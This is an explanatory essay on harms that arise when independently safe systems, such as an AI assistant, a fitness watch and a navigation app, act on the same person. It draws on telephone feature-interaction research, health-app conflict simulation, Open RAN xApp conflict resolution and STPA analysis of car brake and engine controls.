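# Harms that emerge when independently aligned systems intervene on the same person

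## How separately safe systems can harm one person

Technologies that are each safe alone can together harm a person when they act on that person in the same period. Telephone engineers named this problem feature interaction decades ago, when add-on services on the same line began to disrupt each other. Similar problems later appeared in cars, smart homes and medical apps. AI assistants widen the scope of the problem because they book, advise and remind across many parts of a person's life, alongside other products that do the same.

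In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant finds a free slot on a hot day and books its user a meeting across town. The user's fitness watch detects that the user has been sitting all morning and recommends walking there. A navigation app then picks the fastest route, which goes up a steep street without shade. The user follows all three, hurries to arrive on time, and collapses from the heat, even though each product did its job.

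No published report seems to describe harm from exactly this trio. The nearest documented case involves two systems, and snow instead of heat. Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025) reports that a volunteer team rescued two hikers from Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver, in April 2025 and afterwards warned the public against relying on ChatGPT or Google Maps in the backcountry. Futurism's *Wrong Trail* adds that the hikers had planned the trip with both products and set out in flat-soled sneakers. Neither account separates the chatbot's contribution from the map's, so a bad answer from just one of them may have been enough to cause the trouble.

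The separate parts of the example are easier to document. In *I'm sick of fitness watches guilting me into poor life choices*, a column from before the launch of Samsung's Galaxy Watch 6, Hicks described a Garmin watch that recommended a sprint workout when it was 103°F (nearly 40°C) outside, even though it displayed the temperature on its face. Some makers have since dealt with this problem. Bonk (2026) reported in *Runna's new coaching feature will adjust your workout* that the running app Runna now adjusts workouts for local heat and humidity.

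Route choice also affects sun exposure, though unevenly. *The hidden solar cost of urban unfamiliarity* (Liu and Song, 2026) modelled 500 walks on Hong Kong Island and compared the shortest route for each with a shadier one. At noon in July, the shadier routes cut the distance walked in direct sun by 13.5% and added only 2.85% to the length. Only about 54% of the walks benefited, and a tenth of them accounted for roughly half of the total benefit. The study did not estimate how much illness the shade would prevent.

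### Terms

An *individually aligned system* is one that serves its user's interests and stays within its stated safety limits when used alone. Something as simple as a step counter can qualify. A *joint intervention* is the combined effect on one person of several systems acting in the same period, whether or not they have information about one another.

Systems that exchange no data can still affect each other's results through a *shared channel*, which may be a brake, a loudspeaker, a calendar, or the user's attention or body. Two channels matter in the example. The assistant's calendar entry sets the walker's pace, and the walker's body has to absorb the exertion and the heat at once. A *routing system* is software that chooses a person's route, such as a navigation app. (AI engineers also use "routing" for choosing which model answers a query, which is a different thing.)

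### The arithmetic of the trio

We write h(S) for the risk to the user when the set S of systems is active. A is the assistant, B is the wearable and C is the navigation app. Risk is given in heat illnesses per 10,000 trips, with a tolerated limit of 10. The figures below are illustrative.

| Active systems | Risk h(S) | Baseline plus separate effects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
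| Assistant (A) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wearable (B) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Navigation app (C) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B and C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The third column starts from the baseline of 1 and adds what each active system contributes when it acts alone: 1 for the assistant, 2 for the wearable and 1 for the navigation app. For a pair, the remainder is

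h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(none).

The formula adds the baseline back because subtracting both single risks removes it twice. For the assistant and the wearable, the result is 5 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 1. Epidemiologists use the same expression for pairs of risk factors such as diet and smoking, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives its usual name, the *interaction contrast*. A contrast of zero means the two effects add up. A positive contrast means the two systems together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means each system offsets some of the other's harm, as a heat warning might offset the harm from a nudge to exercise.

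For the trio, the single effects and the pair contrasts together predict

1 + (1 + 2 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 2) = 9.

The actual risk is 30. The missing 21 is a three-way term, which appears only when all three systems are active:

h(ABC) − h(AB) − h(AC) − h(BC) + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) − h(none)
= 30 − 5 − 4 − 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 21.

A laboratory testing each product alone would find no risk above 3, and testing every pair would reveal none above 6. An analyst could use these results to predict a risk of 9 for all three together and approve the combination. Each step would be justified by the evidence, but the actual risk would be three times the limit.

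A simple mechanism can produce a jump like this. When only two of the systems act, the user still has a way to limit the strain. Without the navigation app, the user hurries on foot but takes a familiar street with trees. Without the watch, the user takes a bus. Without the assistant's appointment, the user has no deadline and can rest halfway up the hill. When all three systems act, the user has none of these options, and the strain becomes more than their body can handle.

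Something similar may occur in real health data. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) applies the same sums, adapted for relative risks, to deaths among 15,903 Greek women. The three risk factors were low adherence to a Mediterranean diet, obesity and current smoking. Without the third factor, each pair was slightly less harmful than its two separate effects added together, with contrasts of −0.30, −0.23 and −0.25. The three-way term, however, was +1.98. For women with all three factors, adding up the single and pairwise effects would predict a death rate about 1.5 times that of women with none, but the fitted model estimates about 3.5 times.

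The evidence for that term is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 3.96, even with 1,204 deaths in the data. Three-way terms are hard to measure, and a product tester would need very large samples to estimate one precisely. Diet and smoking also differ from software, but in both cases results can be reassuring for every pair and bad for all three together.

The calculation adds risks, but some statisticians would multiply them. The assistant doubles the risk and the wearable triples it, so multiplication would give 6 for the pair, more than the actual 5. Katsoulis and colleagues prefer addition for public health because it tracks the number of extra cases that hospitals must treat. Addition also suits a safety limit, which is itself a number of cases. The choice of scale changes which combinations count as interactions, but the trio's 30 is over the limit either way.

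### Harm without any interaction

Two systems can jointly harm a user even when their effects do not interact. Suppose that each system alone raises a risk from 1 to 7, under the same limit of 10. If their effects add, the risk with both active is 7 + 7 − 1 = 13, which exceeds the limit. The interaction contrast is 13 − 7 − 7 + 1 = 0, so an engineer who searched only for interactions would miss the problem.

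One remedy is to divide the tolerated risk among the products in advance. The limit of 10 leaves 9 above the baseline, so two products could add 4.5 each, and a product that adds 6 would fail its own test. This works as long as the products' effects are additive, but it doesn't protect the walker in the heat. Three products could add 3 each, and the assistant, wearable and navigation app add only 1, 2 and 1 on their own, so all three pass even though together they produce a risk of 30.

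Setting a budget also depends on knowing how many products will share it, and that number can be large. *Cumulative Burden of Digital Health Technologies for Patients With Multimorbidity* (Phi, Montori and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 148 apps and devices suitable for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic lung disease, osteoporosis and osteoarthritis. The makers intended 143 of them (97%) for a single condition or problem. To get the 28 functions that at least three of five clinicians considered important, she would need 15 products, which together include 13 apps and 7 to 10 devices. This total is a calculation, and few patients may ever use that many products. But companies and insurers that buy digital health tools often offer patients several at once, and *Digital health tools and point solutions* reports that the tools can overlap and confuse users.

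Combined effects can also benefit a person. *Digital transformation of mental health services* describes people who assemble their own sets of mental-health apps, perhaps one for sleep, one for mindfulness and one for logging moods, and suggests that small gains from each might add up to a large one. This is more a hope than a measured result, but it is a reason not to treat every combination as a hazard. A rule against using products together would prevent useful combinations as well as harmful ones.

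### A simulated body with twelve apps

The closest research precedent for the trio dates from 2015, when John Stankovic, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, was worried about health apps that different companies build separately but that act on the same body. *When health apps offer conflicting advice* (Kelly, 2015) reports his example of one app that recommends a medicine and another that recommends exercise nobody taking that medicine should do. Stankovic also argued that testing an app on its own cannot guarantee that it is safe alongside other apps, including ones that do not exist yet.

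With two colleagues he built a program to look for such conflicts. Munir, Ahmed and Stankovic (2015), in *EyePhy*, connected apps to HumMod, a simulator that represents human physiology with more than 7,800 variables. Most health apps on sale at the time only gave tips, so the team designed 20 of its own and ran the 12 whose actions HumMod could simulate. Seven of those gave drugs, and the others changed the room's temperature or humidity or suggested exercise, water or food. The program flagged a conflict in either of two situations:

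- one app pushed a bodily variable up while another pushed it down;
- both pushed it the same way, and together they could take it out of its normal range.

The team drew random sets from the 12 apps and checked them against five vital signs, such as heart rate and blood glucose. A pair of apps conflicted 7% of the time. The chance of at least one conflict was 62% among five apps and 99% among ten. Much of the increase comes from the number of possible pairs, which rises from 10 with five apps to 45 with ten.

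The result also depends on which variables are measured. When the team added five kidney variables to the vital signs, the figure for two apps rose from 7% to 34%. In one simulation, the heart drug digoxin and the diuretic spironolactone showed no conflict in blood pressure or heart rate, but digoxin increased blood flow to the kidney and spironolactone reduced it. A maker that monitors only the variable its product is meant to control could easily miss such a conflict.

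These percentages overstate actual harm because Munir and colleagues counted any opposing effects as a conflict, and some are harmless or even welcome. The apps were invented, and the patient was a simulated 37-year-old man. EyePhy's two checks are more instructive than the percentages. When a user installs a new app, EyePhy compares it with the apps already present, one pair of actions at a time. A check like this would pass the assistant, wearable and navigation app. While the apps are running, EyePhy simulates each new request together with everything it has already allowed. This second check could catch a conflict among three systems, provided the simulator represents the relevant part of the body well enough.

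### Five routes to joint harm

Systems can reach a harmful joint result in at least five ways:

- Two systems issue conflicting commands, as when one app turns a heater on and another turns it off.
- One system silences another, for example when a phone's sleep mode mutes a medical alarm.
- Loads that are tolerable one at a time add up to more than the person can bear.
- Two systems form a loop, as when a watch answers signs of stress by adding breaks to the calendar, and an assistant makes room for the breaks by packing the meetings closer together.
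- One system yields and leaves a gap, as when a reminder app drops its medication alerts because a pharmacy app has taken over, while the pharmacy app covers only the prescriptions that it filled.

The case of the walker in the heat belongs mainly to the third route, which EyePhy's check for a joint push out of the normal range also covers. Researchers who study smart homes have documented three of the others. In a smart home, rules such as "if the room is warm, open the window" can come from different apps. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes work on rules whose actions conflict, rules that block the condition another rule needs, and rules that trigger each other in a loop. The survey's own classification omits blocked conditions, which is understandable because the only sign of a blocked rule is that something failed to happen.

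AI agents make the same kind of mistake inside a single phone. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how agents handle what users leave unsaid, includes a user who wants visual alerts for calls during a theatre rehearsal. The agents turned on the flashing light but skipped the separate setting that makes it flash in silent mode. The phone was in silent mode, which they could have checked but did not. One company usually controls a phone's settings and can document how they depend on each other, but nobody has such documentation for an assistant, a watch and a map from three different companies.

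### Neighbouring problems

Many accidents that involve several products are failures of just one. In August 2026 three novice hikers set out for the summit of Mount Shasta in California and needed rescue after a night in a canyon. ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office as saying that Google's assistant Gemini had advised them to carry far less food and water than they needed. Another group near Vancouver planned an alpine hike with Google Maps, which estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for a route that can take 8 to 14 hours, according to The Narwhal. In both cases the advice would have been bad even if the hikers had used no other product. In the notation above, h was already too high for a set containing only that product, and an ordinary test of the product could have exposed the problem.

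The watch in the constructed example could also reasonably be called defective on its own, because it urges a walk in dangerous heat. If it stopped its nudges on hot days, as Runna's adjustment suggests it could, the combined risk from the assistant and the navigation app would be 4. Improving one product is often the easiest way to prevent a joint harm. But the watch scored 3 on its own test, against a limit of 10, so its maker had no reason to look for an improvement. A limit strict enough to fail the watch would also have failed many products that never hurt anyone in any combination.

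Deliberate misuse is a separate subject. An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give each part to a different system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists weak defences against such compositional attacks among the open problems for AI agents. The parts may add up to harm in the same way, but an attacker searches for the harmful combination, while the walker in the heat arrives at one through ordinary use. Defences that look for malicious intent will therefore miss the walker's case.

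Much research on groups of AI systems is about how the systems affect one another, for instance whether trading agents collude or negotiating agents fall into conflict. An assistant, a watch and a navigation app may exchange no messages, have no conflict of interest and have no influence on each other's software, but a person who takes advice from all three still bears the combined burden of following it.

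## Telephone services that disrupted one another

In the 1960s, computers began to control telephone exchanges, the switching centres that connect one line to another. A phone company could then add a service by writing software, and customers could choose the services they wanted and switch many of them on and off themselves. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes the result as

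B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …

where B is the basic telephone call, each F is an added service, and the plus sign stands for the method that combines them. Most of the difficulty comes from the plus sign, because the description of one service seldom covers what happens when another is active.

Telecommunications engineers recognised the problem in the early 1980s, according to Zave's overview page *About Feature Interaction*, and it grew as companies added services. In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) wrote that there were thousands of telephone features, too many for anyone to compare by hand. They also expected outside developers to write new ones without knowing the existing system well. Researchers held the first two international workshops on the subject in 1992 and 1994, and feature interaction became its own field of research.

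Zave defines a *feature* as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose, such as call forwarding or voice mail. A *feature interaction* is any way in which one feature modifies or influences another in determining what the whole system does. Braithwaite and Atlee define interaction almost identically, and neither definition mentions harm. But they use "feature" more narrowly, for something that can only add to something else, and call anything that works alone a service. A fitness watch would then be a service and its reminder to stand up a feature. Zave's wording fits today's products better, since an assistant and a watch each work alone and still change each other's effects.

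Hay and Atlee (2000) point out in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions* that features that different teams write separately can still interact because they all modify the same basic call.

### Three examples, step by step

In Zave's first example, Bob uses Call Forwarding to send all his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice dials Bob's number, the exchange redirects her call to Carol's line. Carol's phone rings because her Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. Bob's forwarding worked as intended, and Carol's Do Not Disturb would have blocked anyone who dialled her directly.

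In another example, an employer offers office workers a Mobility service that sends calls to wherever they are. When Alice signs up, her office number starts forwarding calls to the service. When she works from home, the service looks up her location and rings her there. When she is at her desk, the service sends the call to her office number, which forwards it back to the service, so the call loops and never reaches her. Testing the service only with travelling workers would not have revealed this problem.

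The third case involves e-mail. Bob corresponds with Alice anonymously through a remailer, a service that gives him a substitute address and forwards whatever arrives there. Bob is on vacation and has set up an automatic reply at his real address.

1. Alice writes to Bob's substitute address.
2. The remailer changes the destination to Bob's real address and forwards the message, with Alice still shown as the sender.
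3. The automatic reply swaps the two addresses and answers at once.
4. Alice receives a message from Bob's real address and learns who he is.

Both services worked as specified. The remailer delivered the mail, and the automatic reply told a correspondent that Bob was away. Bob lost his anonymity, and switching either service off afterwards will not restore it. The remailer's records link his two addresses, but the automatic reply has no access to those records. Of Zave's examples, this one most resembles the situation of someone who uses several AI products. An AI assistant that answers its user's mail could make the same disclosure if nobody had told it about the remailer.

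### Twenty pairs out of 28

In *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996), Griffeth, who worked at the telecommunications research company Bellcore, examined eight common telephone features: automatic recall, call waiting, forwarding when busy, call pick-up, caller-number delivery, selective call rejection, three-way calling and 911 emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs of features, 20 had specified interactions. Some pairs had more than one, for a total of 37 interactions.

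The count covers interactions that engineers had already noticed and written rules for, so it does not show how often callers had problems. Some of the 37 interactions were probably useful. The count also includes only pairs of features, and the same eight features can form 56 groups of three.

Many of the conflicts arose because telephones could send only a few distinct signals. A "flash", a brief press on the switch that hangs up the phone, could mean four things: get a dial tone for a new call, add someone to the current call, switch to a caller on hold, or drop the last person added. Suppose Nancy is setting up a three-way call when a fourth person rings. If she presses flash, the exchange cannot determine whether she is answering the new caller or continuing with her conference. Griffeth reports that the usual solution was to turn off one feature while the other was in use, and customers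 had to learn which features they would lose and when.

Internet calling removed this shortage of signals, because a device can send as many distinct messages as its designers like. But Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction, including conflicting goals, shared resources and exceptions to general rules, and finds that internet calling relieves only one of them, overloaded signals.

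### Searching for conflicts before release

Braithwaite and Atlee wanted to find interactions while features were still on paper. In their method, an engineer describes each feature as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in, the events that move it from one to another, and the messages it sends when it moves. A search procedure places two of these machines on top of a model of the basic call, in every arrangement in which the features could meet, and follows each path that a call could take. It reports an interaction in four situations:

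- both features are ready to react to the same signal;
- both try to use a resource that only one can have;
- one changes information that the other uses later;
- one breaks a condition that the other requires.

Caller ID shows how the third check works. One feature displays the caller's number, and another lets callers hide it. When Alice calls with her number hidden, the hiding feature marks the number as altered before the call request leaves her side. On Bob's side, the display feature reaches a step that uses the number, and the procedure reports an interaction because the number is marked. The designers intended this interaction. The procedure can establish that one feature affects another, but a person has to decide whether that is a fault.

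Stepien and Logrippo (1995), in *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS*, found the flash conflict with a different method. They listed the places where two features use the same signal, then worked backwards to see whether a real call could reach both at once. Working backwards avoids some of the enormous number of event orders that a forward search has to consider.

Both methods need a complete and exact description of every feature, in a common notation. Braithwaite and Atlee note that even then the search misses faults that arise from timing or implementation. Hay and Atlee add that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Eight features allow 247 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow more than a million. Many of the features are also already in service, and their owners may be unable to redesign them. An AI assistant would be hard to describe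 completely and exactly, because it has no short list of states and replies.

### Priority lists

A *resolution rule* determines what happens when systems issue conflicting commands or advice. The simplest is a ranking. Zave illustrates it with two features for handling calls to a busy line, perhaps forwarding and voice mail. Feature B1 acts under condition E1, and feature B2 acts under condition E2. If B2 should take precedence, engineers could rewrite B1's condition as "E1 and not E2", but they would have to rewrite it again for every feature added later. With a ranking, they give B2 a higher priority and leave B1 unchanged.

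Cisco's *Feature Interactions* (2011), a chapter from a telephone switch manual, contains a ranking of this kind. When several features react at the same point in a call, the switch follows a built-in table that the phone company cannot change. Forwarding of all calls outranks Do Not Disturb, so if a subscriber has turned on both, the switch forwards the calls.

One footnote in the table covers the combination of call forwarding, distinctive ringing and anonymous call rejection. Distinctive ringing and anonymous call rejection each take priority over forwarding when paired with it, but forwarding takes priority over both when a subscriber has all three. An engineer who tested only the pairs would predict the wrong priority. Similarly, the danger to the walker in the heat appeared only when all three products were active.

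Ranking the features requires one organisation, such as Cisco for its own switch, that knows every feature that might react at a given point and has the authority to rank them. It needs little knowledge of how the features work internally.

Zave (1995) argues in *Secrets of Call Forwarding* that rankings also cannot express some necessary decisions. A ranking can determine which features are active, but not how the same feature should apply twice in a row, as when a forwarded call reaches a line that is itself forwarding, or whether call screening should check the number the caller dialled or the number the call finally reaches. Rankings are also better suited to choices between distinct outcomes than to matters of degree, such as how strongly a car should brake.

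### Features in a chain

Distributed Feature Composition, which Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave conceived in December 1996, avoids many conflicts by connecting features in a chain. Each feature is a separate module, and the messages that set up and control a call travel along the chain in order. A module can pass a message on, change it, or stop it and respond itself.

The order of the services in the chain matters, as one of Zave's examples shows. Call Blocking plays an unwelcome caller a ringing tone without ringing any phone, and Voice Mail records messages when nobody answers. If Voice Mail comes first, it receives the call, gets no answer from further along the chain, and the unwelcome caller can leave a message. Putting Call Blocking first prevents this because the call never reaches Voice Mail.

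An engineer writing a module needs to know the common message format but not which other modules are present. Whoever sets the order of the modules needs to know what every feature is for. Hay and Atlee note that because the modules react one after another, one can stop a message that a later module needed, and engineers who add a new module may have to reconsider what each module stops.

The method worked in real products. The project's history page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, reports that the team delivered eleven advanced features in two months for the first customer trial of CallVantage, AT&T's first public Internet calling service, which later served 100,000 customers. The team then used the method for AT&T's internal teleconferencing. These results show that the chain can support a large service when one company assembles it, but without a comparison with another method, it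 is unclear how many conflicts the chain prevented.

Hay and Atlee proposed a looser arrangement, in which features act independently until they conflict. Each feature reads and changes a shared set of facts about the call, such as who is connected and who is on hold. The emergency-call feature can then block every kind of hold without naming the features that put people on hold, including features that nobody has written yet. This requires everyone to describe holding a call in the same terms.

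Competition makes these conflicts harder to resolve. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, observe that the features in an Internet call can be run by separate organisations that may be unaware of each other or unwilling to cooperate. Amateur programmers can also add features. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, assume that companies cannot or will not exchange information, and look for conflicts while the features are running. The same assumption fits the market for AI assistants and wearables fairly well.

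### Wanted interactions and people's purposes

Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction between features as bad, when many are helpful. A doctor who phones patients from home can use one feature to show the practice's number instead of his home number. If a patient calls back later, another feature routes the call to wherever the doctor is by then. Without the first feature, the patient would have called the doctor's home after he had left. On Cisco's switch, a 911 call suppresses call waiting, so no tone interrupts someone who is reporting an emergency.

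Zave also warns that the right outcome can depend on what people are trying to do. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol, whether a call to Alice should reach Carol's phone can depend on why Alice and Bob each set up forwarding.

Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob's phone, and Bob forwards his to Carol's. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, temporarily working at Carol's phone, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone so that Bob can answer them. If instead Bob is on vacation, Alice has borrowed his office, and Carol is his secretary, Alice's calls should stop at Bob's phone, where she is sitting, rather than go on to Carol. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, so analyzing the settings alone cannot distinguish them.

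In the 1995 paper, Zave traces the confusion to two uses of forwarding. People using "follow me" forwarding expect to answer their own calls at another phone, while those using "delegate" forwarding expect someone else to answer. Do Not Disturb is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that a particular phone should stay quiet or that calls should not reach a particular person.

These distinctions change the verdict on the first example, in which Bob forwards to Carol and her phone rings despite Do Not Disturb. On Zave's analysis, the right behaviour is as follows:

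| What Carol's Do Not Disturb means | Bob is at Carol's phone and expects his calls there | Bob has asked Carol to take his calls |
|---|---|---|
| This phone should stay quiet | No ring | No ring |
| Calls should not reach Carol | Ring | No ring |

So the ring is correct in one case out of four. For example, Carol might be away while Bob looks after her house. If engineers tried to fix the interaction by applying Do Not Disturb to all forwarded calls, Bob would miss his own calls.

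Zave thinks it unreasonable to ask customers to settle such questions when experts cannot answer them. The paper's remedy is to sell separate features for recognisable situations, so that a customer's choice of feature reveals the purpose. That works when a few situations cover most uses. Unlike a telephone exchange, an AI assistant can ask its user about a purpose directly, but it still has to realise that the question matters and pass the answer to the other products.

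Purposes can be hard to infer even for a feature that looks simple. Parents might block calls from their home to a certain number, and their child might then call a friend whose phone forwards to that number. Whether the exchange should connect the call depends on why the parents blocked the number. If they wanted to avoid high charges, it could connect the call, because the friend's family would pay for the forwarded part. If they wanted to keep the child from talking to someone they distrust, it should not. Zave would block the call, reasoning that responsible parents would care more about whom their child talks to than about the charges.

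### Mobile networks in 2026

Engineers are now working on the same problem in Open RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment and software from different companies. RAN stands for radio access network, the part that connects phones to antennas. A central controller runs programs called xApps, each of which adjusts the network to, for example, save energy or improve coverage. A company that supplies a whole closed network can resolve conflicts between its control programs while designing them, as *xTRUCE* (2026) notes, but xApps come from different vendors that cannot design them together.

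*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's usual classification of conflicts. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same control to different values. In an indirect conflict, they adjust different controls that affect the same measure of performance. An implicit conflict comes from a less obvious dependency and may become evident only while the network is running. Under this scheme, the assistant, watch and navigation app would be in indirect conflict, since they change a schedule, an activity and a route, all of which affect the same body.

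*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicts of all three types in a test on real radio equipment with five phones. The researchers divided a cell's capacity into three shares of about a third each. One program moved capacity between the shares as demand changed, while other programs guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each share. In a run of about 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

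The team set up the experiment to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary networks. No share could grow beyond 39%, so no 40% guarantee could be met. In the indirect conflicts, any two guarantees fit within the cell because they add up to 80% of its capacity, but three add up to 120%. Checking each pair against the cell's total capacity would have missed these conflicts.

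After detecting a conflict, a controller must still decide whether to intervene. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) examines an energy-saving program that lowers an antenna's transmit power and a coverage program that raises it. The method predicts the signal strength if both requests go through, with a margin of error based on past mistakes. If the signal would be strong enough even in the pessimistic case, the controller allows both requests. If it would be too weak even in the optimistic case, the controller limits or blocks the power cut. Otherwise, it holds back the power cut and waits up to a second for new measurements before intervening.

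The team compared this method with two others in 20 simulated runs:

| Method | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always wins | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, wait or intervene | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

The flexible method did best on all three measures, though the signal was still too weak at more than half of the decisions. Wadud and colleagues also report 30% fewer interventions than under the fixed ranking, based on one run in which the controller intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts. But the controller also held back the cut in power in another 101 conflicts, and if those count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5%.

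An earlier paper by the same team, *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), simulated four programs and weighed the expected benefit of each intervention against its cost. Only 19.8% of the conflicts seemed worth resolving immediately. Intervening selectively gained 3.9 times as much per intervention as always intervening, although skipping the least valuable interventions would raise that average almost automatically. Similarly, warning someone about every disagreement between their several AI products could take more of their attention than most of the disagreements deserve.

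Almohammedi and colleagues let the controller try out compromises between two power requests in a digital twin, a simulation meant to match the live network. EyePhy used a simulated body in a similar way. Because the twin can drift from the real network, the controller continually compares the twin's predictions with what happens. When the errors grow too large, it returns to the best setting already observed in the live network. In a test with a badly wrong twin, this safeguard reduced the average gap between the achieved result and the best possible one from 11.19 to 0.55 on the study's scale.

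All of these methods rely on a controller that receives the programs' commands before the antennas do. A user's assistant, watch and navigation app share no such controller, and some of their output is advice that only the user can combine.

*xTRUCE* describes a move towards xApps driven by large language models. It notes that these xApps may propose actions based on invented facts, and that existing safeguards for such agents check only one xApp at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, instead use language models to manage the conflicts. One agent decides which of the operator's goals the network can take on together and which xApps should pursue them. If performance then falls below target, a second agent looks for the cause, identifies the type of conflict and guides the first agent's next attempt. The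 team has run the system on a live network, where it finds some conflicts only after they have degraded the service.

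## Brake hold, engine stop-start and cruise control in one car

Several control programs in a car can act on the same brakes and engine, much as xApps act on the same antennas. Three of them may be active while the car waits at a red light:

- *Auto Hold* keeps the brakes on at a standstill, so the driver can take a foot off the pedal.
- *Engine idle stop*, which many drivers know as stop-start, shuts the engine off at a standstill to save fuel and restarts it when the car needs it.
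- *Adaptive cruise control* keeps to a speed that the driver sets and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. In many cars it can also brake to a halt and set off again.

Each function is useful and can meet its own requirements, but they interfere because they share channels. Auto Hold and cruise control both command the brakes, while idle stop and cruise control both affect how hard the engine pushes the car. A typical car with an automatic gearbox creeps forward in Drive if the engine is running and the brakes are off. Whether it is safe to restart the engine therefore depends on the brakes, which idle stop may not control.

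The engine can restart without action by the driver. *Auto Idle Stop*, a section of a car owner's manual, lists several triggers, including a low battery and a cabin temperature too far from its setting. These rules are sensible, since a flat battery would leave the car stranded at the light. The manual also describes a function that briefly holds the brakes when the driver lifts a foot off the pedal to restart the engine. But when a low battery triggers the restart, the driver may not expect the car to move.

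Some drivers report this happening. *Auto Start/Stop used with Auto Brake hold* (Midwestuser1, 2019), a post on an Acura owners' forum, describes the engine restarting during a brake hold, after which the hold released and the car moved forward. The owner tested the two functions together and recommended pressing the brake pedal hard when coming to a stop. In another thread, *Brake Hold Issue* (2019), one driver wrote that his car moved while he was reaching for his food at a Taco Bell, and another that it happened regularly at long stop lights. These posts are unverified, and a fault in the brake hold alone might explain them, but all three drivers mention the engine restarting just before the car moved.

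### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for unsafe commands. In traditional safety analysis, they look for parts that might fail and work out the consequences. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed.

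Thomas gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, sensors on the legs briefly and falsely signalled that it had landed. The software shut down the descent engines, as its requirements specified, so the lander fell and was destroyed.

In another of Thomas's examples, the battery fires on Boeing 787 aircraft in 2013 and 2014, two functions conflicted. One module was supposed to detect smoke and run fans to blow it out of the aircraft, but when the battery voltage dropped, the power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. Although the batteries had failed, the software met all of its requirements, which were inadequate.

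STPA describes a system in terms of controllers, which can be software or people. A controller gives commands, receives feedback and has a *process model*, meaning its information or beliefs about the current state of whatever it controls. Many unsafe commands come from a process model that is wrong. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car moving when its driver has not asked it to.
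2. They draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. They examine each command for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for causes, such as a faulty sensor, delayed feedback or a conflicting command from another controller.

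In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas breaks an unsafe control action into four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. In one example, an operator opens a train's doors while the train is moving. The context matters because an operator should normally open the doors at a platform.

### Adding more controllers

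Analysing one controller's commands at a time can miss a danger that depends on what another controller is doing. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) extended STPA to look for conflicts between controllers. The first application, to three driver-assistance systems, found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road.

*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) presents a method for finding unsafe combinations of commands from one or more control systems, including systems that separate teams developed without coordinating. Its case study covers advanced brake, engine and cruise controls, and the paper names Auto Hold, engine idle stop and adaptive cruise control as controllers that may interfere with one another.

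The method builds on the unsafe control actions that an ordinary STPA has identified. A simplified, made-up example shows how it could apply to the car at the red light.

The car has four controllers, including the driver. Auto Hold can hold or release the brakes, idle stop can stop or restart the engine, and cruise control can brake or accelerate. The driver can brake or accelerate with the pedals.

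It helps to state when each controller gives its commands. Suppose idle stop restarts the engine when the battery is low, and Auto Hold releases the brakes when the engine starts to push, because this usually means the driver has pressed the accelerator.

This example looks for unsafe combinations of brake hold, engine stop-start and cruise control. The car is in Drive on level ground, a pedestrian is crossing in front, and the driver's feet are off both pedals.

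| Auto Hold | Idle stop | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the brakes | Keeps the engine off | Stays still |
| Holds the brakes | Restarts the engine | Stays still |
| Releases the brakes | Keeps the engine off | Stays still |
| Releases the brakes | Restarts the engine | Creeps towards the pedestrian |

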